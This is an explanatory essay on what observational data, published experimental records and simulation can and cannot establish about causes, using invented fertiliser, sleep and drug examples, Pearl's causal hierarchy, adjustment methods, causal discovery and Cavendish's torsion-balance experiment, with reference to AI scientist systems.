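# Scientific discovery without experiments: what data and simulation can and cannot establish

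## What does the claim say, and what counts as an experiment?

Scientists learn about the world by recording what happens and by changing something and recording what follows. Astronomers mostly observe, chemists mostly intervene, and nearly every field now also uses theory and computer simulation. According to a claim with roots in statistics and the philosophy of science, a reasoner that can read data and run simulations but cannot act on the world is limited in what it can discover, however well it reasons.

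The claim matters more in practice now that research groups are building "AI scientists", software that proposes hypotheses, plans tests and interprets results with little human help. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that such systems cannot replace physical tests entirely by forming and checking their hypotheses on large stores of existing data. How widely that conclusion applies depends on what the data include and what counts as an experiment.

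### Does fertiliser raise the harvest?

Suppose a surveyor visits 200 maize farms in one district, half of which use fertiliser, and finds a good harvest on 80% of the fertilised farms and 20% of the rest. Fertiliser may raise yields, or richer farms, which also have better land and irrigation, may buy more of it.

The survey produces *observational data*, which are records of what happened when nobody set the variables of interest on purpose. King (2026) stresses in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that every observation depends on decisions about where, when and how to measure, such as where an astronomer points a telescope. The survey data are still observational because the farmers decided for their own reasons whether to buy fertiliser. If wealth affects both whether they buy it and how much they harvest, it is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables vary together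 even if neither affects the other.

An invented example shows how bad this can get. Suppose wealth alone determines the harvest. 100 rich farms always have a good harvest, 100 poor farms never do, and 80 of the rich farms and 20 of the poor ones buy fertiliser. Then 80% of fertilised farms have good harvests, compared with 20% of the others, although the fertiliser does nothing. Now suppose instead that wealth is irrelevant and fertiliser raises the chance of a good harvest from 20% to 80%. A survey that recorded only fertiliser and harvest would look the same in both cases.

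An *intervention* would distinguish the two districts. It sets a variable from outside the system, so that the variable's usual causes no longer determine it. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, writes this as do(X = x). In both districts, P(good harvest | fertiliser), the chance of a good harvest on a farm that happens to use fertiliser, is 0.8. P(good harvest | do(fertiliser)) is the chance of a good harvest if we give fertiliser to every farm. It is 0.5 in the district where wealth causes good harvests, because only the rich half of the farms prospers, and 0.8 in the district where fertiliser causes them.

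An *experiment* is an intervention made to learn from the result, usually with a comparison and with other influences held fixed or randomised. A government that hands out free fertiliser to win votes is making an intervention but not running an experiment.

*How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2008) reports six field trials in Busia, a poor district of western Kenya, where only 37% of the farmers in the sample had ever used fertiliser. That figure alone cannot show whether farmers were missing a good investment or knew it to be a bad one. On each farm, field officers marked out three small adjacent plots. In the early trials, the plots were randomly assigned to get fertiliser, to get the full package that the agriculture ministry recommended (including hybrid seed), or to be farmed as usual. The plots on each farm had the same owner and nearly the same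 soil, so wealth could not explain a difference between them.

Yields rose by an average of 28%, 48% and 63% with a quarter, a half and a whole teaspoon of fertiliser per planting hole. Half a teaspoon returned 36% over a season, but a quarter barely broke even and a whole teaspoon lost money. The ministry's package raised yields the most, by 91%, but also lost the most money. So both accounts were partly right, depending on the dose.

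A *natural experiment* is a change made by nature or circumstance that resembles a deliberate intervention. Sri Lanka banned imports of chemical fertiliser in May 2021 and lifted the ban in November. Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2023), in *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare*, used the ban to estimate the value of fertiliser to a farming economy, and found dramatic declines in production. The country had imported more than 95% of its fertiliser, and import volumes fell by over 99% within four months, according to a later summary by Ghose and colleagues. The ban hit rich and poor farms together, which makes wealth a less likely explanation for the losses. It is still weaker evidence than the Kenyan plots, because nobody assigned some districts at random to keep their imports, and one year's weather differs from the next. Farmers also rushed to organic substitutes, but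 *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* reports that the supply fell short of national demand. The losses therefore measure the effect of a sudden ban, which may differ from the effect of giving up chemical fertiliser after years of preparation.

A *simulation* is a computation of how a system would behave if a given model of it were true. An agronomist might write equations for how maize takes up nitrogen, set the fertiliser to any dose, and compute the harvest. This intervenes on the equations and leaves the field unchanged. King describes simulation as a form of deduction, in which the output follows from the model, its parameters and its starting conditions. If any of these is wrong, the output can be wrong too. For example, if the agronomist assumes that nitrogen helps maize grow, the simulated crop will grow with added nitrogen whether or not real maize would.

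### Three claims that people run together

The claim that science needs experiments can mean any of three things, and people often argue for one as though that proved the others.

The *causal claim* is that observational data cannot answer some questions about cause and effect without added assumptions. The two invented districts are an example, since surveying a million farms would only pin down the 80% and the 20% more exactly. Pearl's short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sorts questions into three levels, which he elsewhere calls the ladder of causation: seeing (what does this symptom suggest?), doing (what if I take aspirin?) and imagining (would my headache have stopped without it?). Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. His example is a shop that is considering doubling a price. Its sales records show how customers behaved at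 the old prices, but those customers may behave quite differently at the new ones.

The causal hierarchy theorem makes this point precise, so the support for the causal claim is mathematical and no new dataset will overturn it. The clause about assumptions remains open. A surveyor who also recorded wealth could compare farms of similar wealth and would get the right answer in both invented districts, provided that nothing else affects both purchases and harvests. Whether such assumptions hold in practice is an empirical question, and the most direct check is to compare estimates from observational data with randomised trials of the same treatment.

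The *information claim* is that a fixed body of data and theory contains a limited amount of information about the world, even if all the data come from perfect experiments. The Kenyan trials, for example, cover three doses of one top dressing, and one official package, on maize in one district. To draw conclusions about cassava on a different soil, one has to reason from theory or from other trials. The disagreement is about how far such reasoning can extend.

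Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that the published record is less complete than it looks. Journals favour positive results, and laboratory know-how (which reagents vary between suppliers, which published recipes need an unwritten adjustment) is rarely published. More papers of the same kind would not fill the gap. They cite Raccuglia and colleagues (2016), whose model, trained on previously unpublished failed syntheses, beat experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds, so the failures evidently contained useful information.

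There is also evidence that existing records contain more than people have drawn from them. King recounts how, in 1986, Don Swanson connected two groups of papers that no publication had joined. One group linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, to thick blood, and in the other, fish oil thinned blood. Together they suggested that fish oil might help these patients, although, as King says of such connections generally, it takes experimental evidence to establish whether they are correct. No theorem determines how much can be inferred from a given set of records, so the information claim has to be judged by how well predictions from existing data have matched later measurements of things nobody had yet measured. That track record could easily differ between fields.

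The *speed claim* is that experiments can provide the answers but take time, and so limit the pace of discovery. The Kenyan trials ran over six growing seasons. A bigger budget could have put more farms into each season, but nobody could have made the maize ripen sooner. The time a test takes varies enormously between fields. Bisht and colleagues note that a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, gives a result within seconds. An approximate quantum-mechanical calculation of a material's stability takes hours and gives only a proxy, while an attempt to make the material can take months. Tomašev and colleagues expect that as hypotheses come to take almost no effort to generate, the backlog will move to laboratory testing. The writer Kevin Kelly dismissively calls the belief that intelligence alone could get round such delays "thinkism". Evidence on the speed claim covers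 budgets, how long tests take, how many can run at once, and how many a better reasoner would need.

One of the three claims can fail while another holds. If every experiment took a second, the speed claim would be false, but this would not affect the causal claim. If a system accurately predicted new results from old experiments, that would weaken the information claim in its field but not the causal claim, because the old experiments were interventions.

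### Four systems "without experiments"

The phrase "a system that cannot experiment" is just as slippery. It covers at least four cases.

| System | In the fertiliser case | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Only watches | Has the farm survey | Causal questions that its assumptions cannot settle |
| Reads the experimental record (stored results of experiments that others have carried out) | Has the survey and the Kenyan trial results | Questions nobody has tested, and results nobody published |
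| Reads and also simulates | Can compute harvests from a crop model as well | Whatever the model omits or gets wrong |
| Can ask people or laboratories to run tests | Can request a trial on cassava | The time and cost of the tests, and which ones others agree to run |

For AI, the most important distinction is between learning from observations and learning from text, and Pearl changed his mind about it. In 2018 he held that machine learning had not climbed past the bottom level of his ladder. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him about this again after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Pearl replied that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore", because training text may itself contain causal information about doing and imagining, the higher levels of the ladder. He said he had overlooked this possibility. He added that a system trained on records of actual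 firing squads could not understand the question of what would have happened if one rifleman had held his fire, but a system trained on writing about causes could answer it with enough prompting.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, draw a general distinction between how a learner receives its data ("passive") and how the data arose ("observational"). The results of an experiment are still experimental when somebody else reads the paper, so a language model that has read the Kenyan study has the outcome of do(fertiliser) at second hand. Butkus (2025) makes the same objection to Pearl's earlier view.

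A language model can have causal information without being able to use it. Zečević et al. conjecture in *Causal Parrots* that language models recite causal facts from their training text without reasoning causally themselves. Pearl thought that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need to be prompted again for an inoculation problem with the same structure as the firing squad problem. Those judgements concern models from 2023 or earlier, and even then there was evidence that passive training could teach more than recitation.

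Lampinen and colleagues trained an agent purely by imitation, on records of an expert's experiments. The expert intervened on each of five variables to find out which affected which, then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. Variable D did not influence variable E in any of the training systems. The researchers then put the agent into new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. The agent found the link through its own interventions and scored close to the optimum. Only observing the new systems was not enough. So the agent had learned how to experiment from the records, but it still had to experiment to learn about a system they did not cover.

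*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) found that interventional evidence was enough to teach a language model the direction of causation, with 41 of 50 test answers correct. When observational correlations competed with that evidence, only 18 answers were correct and 19 reversed the direction. The score recovered once the experimenters removed the correlations from the material in front of the model. The scientific literature also mixes these two kinds of evidence, so a model that has read a decisive trial may still base its answer on an observational survey.

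Systems that can request tests lack experiments only in the sense that they can't physically carry them out. King's survey describes Co-Scientist and Robin, groups of language-model agents that propose biomedical hypotheses and depend on people for at least part of the laboratory work. He contrasts them with Adam, an earlier machine that chose and physically ran its own experiments on yeast genes. When such a system can get a question tested, it can receive new interventional evidence, so the causal claim and the information claim lose most of their force for that question, but the speed claim is unaffected.

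Any AI model trained on scientific papers and databases has learned from the results of past experiments, and one that can write and run code can also run simulations. A limit on what observation alone can establish therefore does not apply to it unchanged. Tomašev and colleagues argue from the bottom level of Pearl's ladder, using electronic health records as their example, that experimental validation remains necessary. Their argument is sound for a system that has only health records, subject to any assumptions one is willing to add, but the ladder alone does not support their conclusion for a system that has also read the trials of the same drugs. The case then depends on the information claim, which concerns whether anyone has run the relevant experiment and whether the result was published.

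## When can observation alone show what causes what?

Take a system that has only health records, with no trials to read. Suppose the records note two things about each of 1,000 patients: whether they sleep badly (X = 1) and whether they have low mood (Y = 1). 400 patients have both problems, 400 have neither, 100 only sleep badly and 100 only have low mood. The probabilities are therefore 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and at least three stories fit them exactly:

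- Bad sleep causes low mood. Half of the patients sleep badly for reasons of their own, and 80% of them get low mood, compared with 20% of those who sleep well.
- Low mood causes bad sleep, with the same numbers the other way round.
- Chronic pain, which nobody recorded, causes both. Half of the patients are in pain, and they are the ones who sleep badly. Pain also raises the chance of low mood from 20% to 80%, and sleep itself does nothing to mood.

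If we kept everyone awake, the probability of low mood, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), would be 0.8 in the first story and 0.5 in the other two. A doctor thinking of prescribing sleeping pills needs to know which story is true, because curing everyone's insomnia would cut low mood from 50% of patients to 20% if bad sleep is the cause, and would leave it at 50% otherwise. As with the farm survey, the doctor could not find out by collecting more records.

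Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024), in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, treat distinguishing a direct cause from a hidden common cause as the simplest case of a general problem. Intervening on one of the two variables settles that case, but they prove that no set of interventions on the recorded variables can detect some other differences. For example, such interventions could not show whether sleep affects mood directly or through an unmeasured hormone.

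### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl's three levels correspond to three calculations on the same mathematical object, a *structural causal model*. The model has four parts: background variables, whose values are set outside the model; the variables of interest; an equation giving each variable of interest as a function of its causes and the background variables; and a probability for each combination of background values. A *causal graph* leaves out the equations and probabilities and shows only an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. We represent do(X = x) by replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving the other equations unchanged.

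Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, illustrate the levels with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have an unobservable natural resistance to a disease. High blood pressure affects 95% of the resistant patients and none of the others. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without it. On the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Off the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

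*Seeing* means running the equations unchanged and counting how many patients survive. The survival rate is 74% among treated patients and 32% among untreated patients, so the drug appears to more than double survival.

*Doing* means replacing the doctors' rule with a fixed choice to treat everyone or no one. If everyone gets the drug, only the resistant 25% survive. If nobody gets it, survival is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 40%. On average, the drug therefore causes 15 more deaths per 100 patients. The simple comparison made the drug look beneficial because 74% of treated patients, but only 3% of untreated patients, had high blood pressure, which only resistant patients get.

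*Imagining* means rerunning the equations for a particular patient with the same background values but a different treatment. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived on the drug, while about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died on it. So the doctors were choosing well, and 44% of all patients survive under their rule, more than if they treated everyone or no one.

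### Getting the right answer from the records

Someone who has only the records can still find the 25% and the 40%, provided that the records include blood pressure. They would first split the patients into two groups:

| | Share of all patients | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

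Then they would average survival over the two groups, using each group's share of *all* patients instead of its share of the treated or the untreated. This is called *adjustment*, and the formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values z of the recorded symptom.

Without an experiment, this correctly gives 1.00 × 0.2375 + 0.016 × 0.7625 = 0.25 for treating everyone and 0.70 × 0.2375 + 0.307 × 0.7625 = 0.40 for treating no one.

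Adjustment works here because, among patients with the same blood pressure, whatever decides who gets the drug is unrelated to survival. The general condition is Pearl's *back-door criterion*. The variables we adjust for must not be effects of the treatment, and they must block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. In this example, the only such path runs from the drug back to blood pressure, then to resistance and then to survival, and adjusting for blood pressure blocks it.

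If nobody recorded blood pressure, the data give only the misleading survival rates, 74% with the drug and 32% without, and weak limits on the drug's effect. Treated survivors make up 21.5% of all patients. The 71% who went untreated might all have died on the drug or all have lived, so survival if everyone were treated could be anywhere from 21.5% to 92.5%. By the same reasoning, survival if no one were treated could be anywhere from 22.7% to 51.7%. The drug's effect could therefore be anywhere from 30 points of harm to 70 points of benefit. For any yes-or-no treatment and outcome, this range is exactly 100 points wide and includes zero, so without further assumptions the records can never rule out that the treatment does nothing.

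Adjustment also fails if doctors give the drug to every patient with high blood pressure, because the records then contain no untreated patients with high blood pressure to compare them with.

A wrong graph is worse, because the records may not reveal the error. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a second model that produces the same records of treatment, symptom and survival, but in which the drug has no effect. In this model, the unrecorded factor that makes doctors depart from their usual rule also affects survival. Survival would be 44% no matter who got the drug. An analyst who adjusted for blood pressure would still estimate survival at 25% with the drug and 40% without it, and would report that a harmless drug kills 15 patients in 100. The original graph is compatible with every possible pattern in the three recorded variables, so no amount of data on them could have contradicted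 it.

Even the right graph needs a link between what happened and what would happen under an intervention. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, compare three mathematical frameworks for cause and effect and find such a link in each. In one, the link is *consistency*, which means that a patient who happened to take the drug fared just as they would have if assigned it. Consistency can fail when the "treatment" is vague, as in their example of the effect of obesity on heart disease. The many ways to change someone's weight may affect the heart differently, so do(obesity) has no clear meaning.

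### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues show that these examples are typical. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* covers structural causal models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, in which no variable indirectly causes itself. For a given true model, a higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model on all the lower-level facts also agrees with it on all the higher-level facts. If doing collapsed to seeing, we could infer every causal effect from correlations. They prove that for almost all of these models, no level collapses.

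"Almost all" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models has zero chance of having a collapse. Exceptions can still exist, just as a dart has zero chance of landing exactly on a given line even though the line is there. For instance, if Y always copies X without error, experiments settle every question about what would have happened otherwise. All the exceptions concern the step from doing to imagining. In every model, observation alone leaves some questions about the effects of doing something unanswered.

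The proof of that last point has two parts. Suppose that one recorded variable affects another in the true model. We can then build a rival model in which no recorded variable affects any other. A single hidden variable sets them all together, and each combination of values has the same probability as in the records. The chronic pain story is a rival of this kind for sleep and mood.

Suppose instead that no recorded variable affects any other. We can then add an effect that leaves the recorded data unchanged. Imagine four equally common types of patient. The first type takes a drug and survives, but would have survived without it. The second takes it and dies, and would have died without it. The third doesn't take it and survives, and would also have survived with it. The fourth doesn't take it and dies, but would have survived with it. Half of the treated patients survive and so do half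 of the untreated, so treatment and survival are uncorrelated. Yet giving the drug to everyone would raise survival from 50% to 75%. So neither a zero correlation nor a strong one proves whether there is an effect.

Experiments have a similar limit, because even complete experimental data leave some questions about individuals open. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with two models that fit the same trial result. Suppose a perfect randomised trial finds that half of the patients survive with a drug and half survive without it. In the first model, the drug does nothing. In the second, it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. A treated patient who died would also have died without the drug in the first model, but would have lived without it in the second.

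Bareinboim and colleagues add that no amount of computing time, memory or data from a lower level will make up for the missing information. Better reasoning alone therefore does not remove the limit set by the theorem, because even an algorithm that searches the records more thoroughly cannot distinguish between two models that imply the same records.

The theorem concerns all the facts at a level taken together, so observation can still answer some particular questions. If 99% of patients already take a drug, we know what survival would be under universal treatment to within one percentage point. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating the theorem as a general impossibility result for causal inference. It shows that inferring the effects of an intervention from observational records requires something besides the records, and much of their work is about how little else can suffice.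 They also note that scientists can compute what an intervention would do where they know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics and parts of molecular biology.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version of the theorem that addresses whether data can verify the extra assumptions. They call a hypothesis *verifiable* if there is a series of statistical tests that, as data accumulate, becomes nearly certain to accept the hypothesis if it is true, and that keeps the chance of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit at every stage. They show that no assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary inferences from doing to imagining is verifiable, even for someone who could run every conceivable experiment indefinitely.

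Their proof about verification covers only that upper step, but a simpler argument gives much the same result for the step from seeing to doing. An assumption that leaves only one answer must exclude other models that fit the same records, so those records cannot justify excluding them. Data can sometimes refute a causal assumption, for example when a graph implies that two variables are unrelated and they turn out to be related. But passing such a test does not show that the assumption is true.

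### What each way round costs

**A known graph.** Adjustment is one application of a more general method, Pearl's *do-calculus*. Its three rules let us ignore an observation, treat an intervention as an observation, or drop an intervention, and the graph determines when each rule applies. If repeated use of the rules removes every intervention (written "do") from the expression for an effect, the effect is *identifiable*, meaning that we can compute it from the records given the graph. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) establishes exactly which causal questions can be answered from lower-level information in this way and gives algorithms for answering them. No method can answer the remaining questions without assuming more than the graph.

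Every effect is identifiable if the graph has no hidden common causes. Otherwise, whether an effect is identifiable depends on where the hidden common causes are. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with the same graph, in which X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. The models produce identical observational data, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

A causal graph can sometimes give an answer even when the confounder is unrecorded. In the two invented farming districts, wealth explained the survey results in one and fertiliser explained them in the other. Suppose the surveyor never asks about wealth but measures nitrogen in the soil. Nitrogen is high on 90% of fertilised farms and 10% of the others, and fertiliser can affect the harvest only through nitrogen. In the wealth district, 80% of fertilised farms have good harvests whether their nitrogen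 is high or low. In the fertiliser district, 87.5% of high-nitrogen farms have good harvests, compared with 12.5% of low-nitrogen farms.

The surveyor can now work out how fertiliser changes nitrogen, then how nitrogen changes harvests among farms that made the same choice about fertiliser, and combine the two. In the wealth district, this gives a 50% chance of a good harvest with or without fertiliser; in the fertiliser district, it gives 80% with fertiliser and 20% without. This method, called *front-door adjustment*, gives the right answer in both districts. However, it assumes that wealth is connected to soil nitrogen only through buying fertiliser. In practice, rich farmers often have better land to begin with, and then the method fails.

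In practice, researchers must first obtain the causal graph. *Causal attribution from retrospective data*, a study of Canadian caribou, states that predicting the effect of a change requires either experimental evidence or a graph of all the causal paths, including any unobserved common causes. How well such analyses agree with real trials is a separate empirical question.

An **instrumental variable** changes who gets the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way and shares no causes with it. Suppose a landslide blocks the road to half of the villages in the fertiliser district. Only 30% of farms there buy fertiliser, compared with 70% elsewhere, and only 38% have good harvests, compared with 62%. Dividing the 24-point difference in harvests by the 40-point difference in purchases gives the correct effect of 60 points, without any record of wealth. In the wealth district, a landslide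 like this would not change harvests.

The calculation is right only if the landslide affected harvests through fertiliser alone. If it also kept out hired labour or brought mud down on the fields, we would wrongly attribute the resulting losses to the lack of fertiliser. If fertiliser helps some farms more than others, the 60 points apply only to the farms whose purchases the landslide changed, and even that assumes the landslide led nobody to buy more.

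*Causal discovery* algorithms try to infer the causal graph from patterns of independence in the records. For example, flat batteries and empty tanks are unrelated in cars generally, but among cars that will not start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. We would expect two unrelated things to become related among cases with a shared result if both are causes of that result. If there are no hidden common causes, this pattern fixes the direction of both arrows from cause to result without any intervention.

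Many other patterns do not show which way the causation runs. If X affects Z and Z affects Y, then X and Y are unrelated among cases with the same Z. The same is true if Y affects Z and Z affects X. Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*, and no test of independence can tell them apart. Bareinboim and colleagues give a pair of such models that produce identical records. With one choice of parameters, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.82 in one model and 0.5 in the other. Independence tests on sleep and mood alone cannot show which affects the other, because there is no third variable to hold fixed. Experiments can tell equivalent graphs apart, and the number needed depends on the graph.

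The algorithms usually also assume *faithfulness*, meaning that any independence in the records comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel out. Ibeling and Icard cite a theorem that, for any given graph, exact cancellations have probability zero if the strengths of the effects come from a smooth distribution. The theorem is less reassuring about systems that cancel disturbances by design. A good thermostat raises the heating as the weather gets colder and keeps the room at 20 degrees, so the room temperature has no correlation with the heating, even though the heating keeps the room warm. Living bodies regulate themselves in similar ways. In a finite sample, effects that *nearly* cancel are also hard to tell from no effect.

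The noise in the relationship between two variables can sometimes show which one is the cause. Suppose X is the roll of a die and Y is X plus the result of a coin toss, counted as 0 or 1. For each value of X, Y has two equally likely values. The uncertainty about X, however, depends on Y. If Y is 4, X could be 3 or 4, but if Y is 1, X must be 1. So no equation of the form "X is a function of Y plus independent noise" fits the data. If we assume that one variable causes the other, and that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, X must be the cause.

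Ibeling and Icard note that researchers can recover an entire causal model from observation alone if all the equations are linear, the noise does not follow a bell curve and there are no hidden common causes. Each of these conditions is an assumption about the world. Without some restriction on the equations, researchers can fit any data on two variables with a model in which either one causes the other. Even with such a restriction, the sleep and mood records would not show which causes which, because the same rule with the same 20% error rate describes them in both directions.

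**Differences between places.** If X causes Y, the way Y responds to X should stay the same when X becomes more common for some unrelated reason. For example, we could compare the original patients with those at a second clinic, where the ultimate cause (bad sleep, low mood or pain, depending on the story) affects 80% of patients instead of half. If bad sleep causes low mood, 80% of bad sleepers at the second clinic still have low mood. If low mood causes bad sleep, the figure rises to 94%. Finding 80% would therefore rule out low mood as the cause, but not pain, which also gives 80%. This treats the difference between clinics as if it were the result of an experiment, so we have to assume that we know which variable changed and that the clinics differ only in how common the cause is, not in how it works.

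### Can a good prior settle it?

A Bayesian might object that certainty is too much to ask for. Scientists never have proof, so a good reasoner should simply give each causal story a probability and update it as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule for comparing two stories A and B is

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The term in square brackets after the equals sign is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better A predicted the data than B did. For any given set of records, all three sleep and mood stories assign the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is exactly 1. Someone who starts out thinking it three times as likely that bad sleep causes low mood as that pain causes both will still think so after reading a billion records, because multiplying the prior odds by 1 leaves them unchanged.

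A more sophisticated version of the objection is that real hypotheses don't come with exact numbers. "Low mood causes bad sleep" covers many models, with different values for how common low mood is and how strongly it affects sleep. To get the probability of the data under a hypothesis, a Bayesian averages over these values, weighted by a prior. The averages for the two causal directions can differ even if each direction includes a model that fits the data perfectly.

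*Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) gives conditions under which Bayesian model selection can tell such families of causal models apart. The method requires priors. *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) applies a similar approach to pairs of variables like sleep and mood. With this approach, even infinitely many samples only make one causal structure more or less likely than another.

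For example, suppose that in another survey 30% of people sleep badly and 10% have low mood. We know nothing about the strength of any effect, so for each causal direction we give every probability in the model an independent, uniform prior. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.3 to 1 in favour of low mood causing bad sleep, whether the survey covers 1,000 people or a billion. The ratio depends only on how common the two conditions are, not on whether they occur together. With these priors, it always favours the condition whose frequency is further from 50% as the cause. If we instead put a uniform prior on the four joint probabilities and use it for both directions, the ratio is exactly 1.

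So the 2.3 came from our choice of prior, which assumes that the frequency of a cause and the strength of its effect are independent. That may sometimes be a reasonable guess about how nature works, but it is the same sort of assumption as those in the previous section, expressed as a probability.

Of course, a prior can draw on past experiments, such as studies of sleep deprivation, but then its information came from interventions.

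### "No causes in, no causes out"

We can't draw causal conclusions from purely statistical premises, so at least one premise has to be causal. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed this up in 1989 with the slogan "no causes in, no causes out". Ibeling and Icard present the causal hierarchy theorem as a formal version of her slogan.

People who work on causal discovery reply that, under quite modest assumptions, observational data can reveal some causes. In the car example, the algorithm needed no information about batteries. It used general principles about how causes produce correlations and a preference for simple graphs over ones that require effects to cancel by coincidence. Bareinboim and colleagues agree that "arguably mild" assumptions like these often reveal fragments of the causal graph. In *Rabbit Hunting*, a reply to Cartwright, Glymour credits her with clearly distinguishing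 causation from association, but says that the formal work he began with his students led to a practical theory of causal inference and prediction.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as putting causes in. If it means assuming only specific causal facts, such as that flat batteries stop cars, Cartwright's slogan is too strong. If it also includes assuming general principles like faithfulness, the slogan holds, because faithfulness is itself a claim about how causes behave. Pearl has developed methods of both kinds, but on this point he sides with Cartwright. His survey *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) stresses that all causal claims are conditional on assumptions, and he has written more than once that every causal conclusion depends on some assumption that observational studies cannot test.

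The general principles are most useful when there are many variables, few hidden common causes and little self-regulation. Astronomers can often rule out hidden common causes because they know the forces involved. Such causes are much harder to rule out in a hospital database, because doctors choose treatments partly based on things they notice but never write down.

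## What does a scientist gain by choosing the experiment?

If a hospital tosses a coin to decide who gets a drug, the choice can't depend on anything its doctors noticed but never wrote down. By controlling the conditions, scientists can also separate a faint effect from stronger ones, produce effects that rarely occur outside a laboratory, and greatly reduce the number of tests needed to find an answer.

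### Weighing the Earth in a closed room

By the late eighteenth century, astronomers could predict the Moon's path without knowing the Earth's mass. An orbit depends on that mass multiplied by the strength of gravity, now called G. A heavy Earth with a small G and a light Earth with a large G would produce the same orbits and make stones fall at the same rate, so observing more orbits or falling stones could not show which was right. To find out, somebody had to measure the gravitational pull of an object whose mass they already knew.

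In *Experiments to Determine the Density of the Earth* (1798), Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational pull between lead weights. He hung a light wooden arm, six feet long, from a thin wire, with a two-inch lead ball at each end. When he brought a much larger lead weight up to each ball, the two weights pulled the arm round in the same direction until the twist in the wire stopped it. The time the arm took to swing back and forth gave the stiffness of the wire, from which he could calculate the force.

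The pull on each ball was at most one fifty-millionth of its weight. If one side of the arm's case was slightly warmer than the other, air would rise on that side and sink on the other, and the draught would move the arm too. Cavendish therefore shut the apparatus in a room, moved the weights with a cord that ran through the wall, and read the arm's position through telescopes. In most runs, he swung the weights from one side of the balls to the other and measured how far the arm moved. A constant push, such as one from a slight twist left in the wire, did not affect that distance.

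Even so, the arm often kept creeping for half an hour or more after Cavendish moved the weights. He tested possible causes one at a time. To see whether the wire was slowly giving way, he held it twisted for two or three hours and released it, but the arm did not creep back. To see whether the weights had become magnetic, he turned them half round, which would have reversed their magnetism, and the arm stayed still. Then he put lamps under the weights. Half an hour after he moved them, the arm had shifted by 14 divisions of its scale instead of about three, although the weights had warmed just enough that they no longer felt cool. When he chilled them with ice, the arm crept the other way.

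In ordinary runs, Cavendish's weights were a few tenths of a degree warmer than the air by the case. Each time he moved them, gravity and a warm draught pushed the arm the same way, so watching more runs of that kind could not have separated the two effects. Heating and cooling the weights changed the draught without changing their gravitational pull.

Cavendish measured the Earth's density as 5.48 times that of water, close to the modern figure of 5.51. An earlier estimate, based on the gravitational pull of the Scottish mountain Schiehallion, was 4.5. That method depended on an estimate of the density of the rock inside the mountain, whereas Cavendish could weigh the lead he used.

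He still worried that draughts might always push the same way and bias the average. He answered that the results had stayed close together in different weather, with different temperature gaps and with the arm in different parts of the case. An error would be unlikely to persist through so many deliberate changes to the set-up. Philosophers call this reasoning an *argument from coincidence*, and *Philosophy of Scientific Experiment* (2023) associates it with Ian Hacking and Nancy Cartwright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* adds that scientists need other checks when they have only one type of instrument or cannot intervene, as in much of astronomy. For example, they can test whether the instrument reproduces known phenomena.

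### What counts as changing only one thing?

When Cavendish moved warm weights, he changed both their gravitational pull on the arm and the air around the arm. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward sets out the conditions an intervention must meet to avoid this problem. An intervention on X with respect to Y must override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be unrelated to anything else that affects Y. If X is the weights' gravitational pull and Y is the arm's motion, moving warm weights fails the second condition, because it also affects the arm through the air.

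Woodward bases his account of causation on this idea. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, at least while certain other variables stay fixed. A falling barometer needle often comes before a storm but does not cause it, because pushing the needle down by hand would not bring rain. On this view, "fertiliser causes good harvests" is a claim about what would happen if someone changed the fertiliser, which an experiment tests directly.

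One objection is that nobody can manipulate many causes. The Moon causes tides, but nobody can move it, and any real process that did might disturb the seas in other ways. Woodward answers that an intervention need not be practical, or even physically possible, as long as there is a definite answer to what would happen under it. Newton's laws give that answer for the Moon. Critics reply that the laws then settle the question and the idea of an intervention adds nothing. They also object that the account is circular, because "intervention" is itself a causal idea. Woodward concedes that he has not defined causation in non-causal terms, but argues that we can check whether something is an intervention on X without already knowing whether X affects Y.

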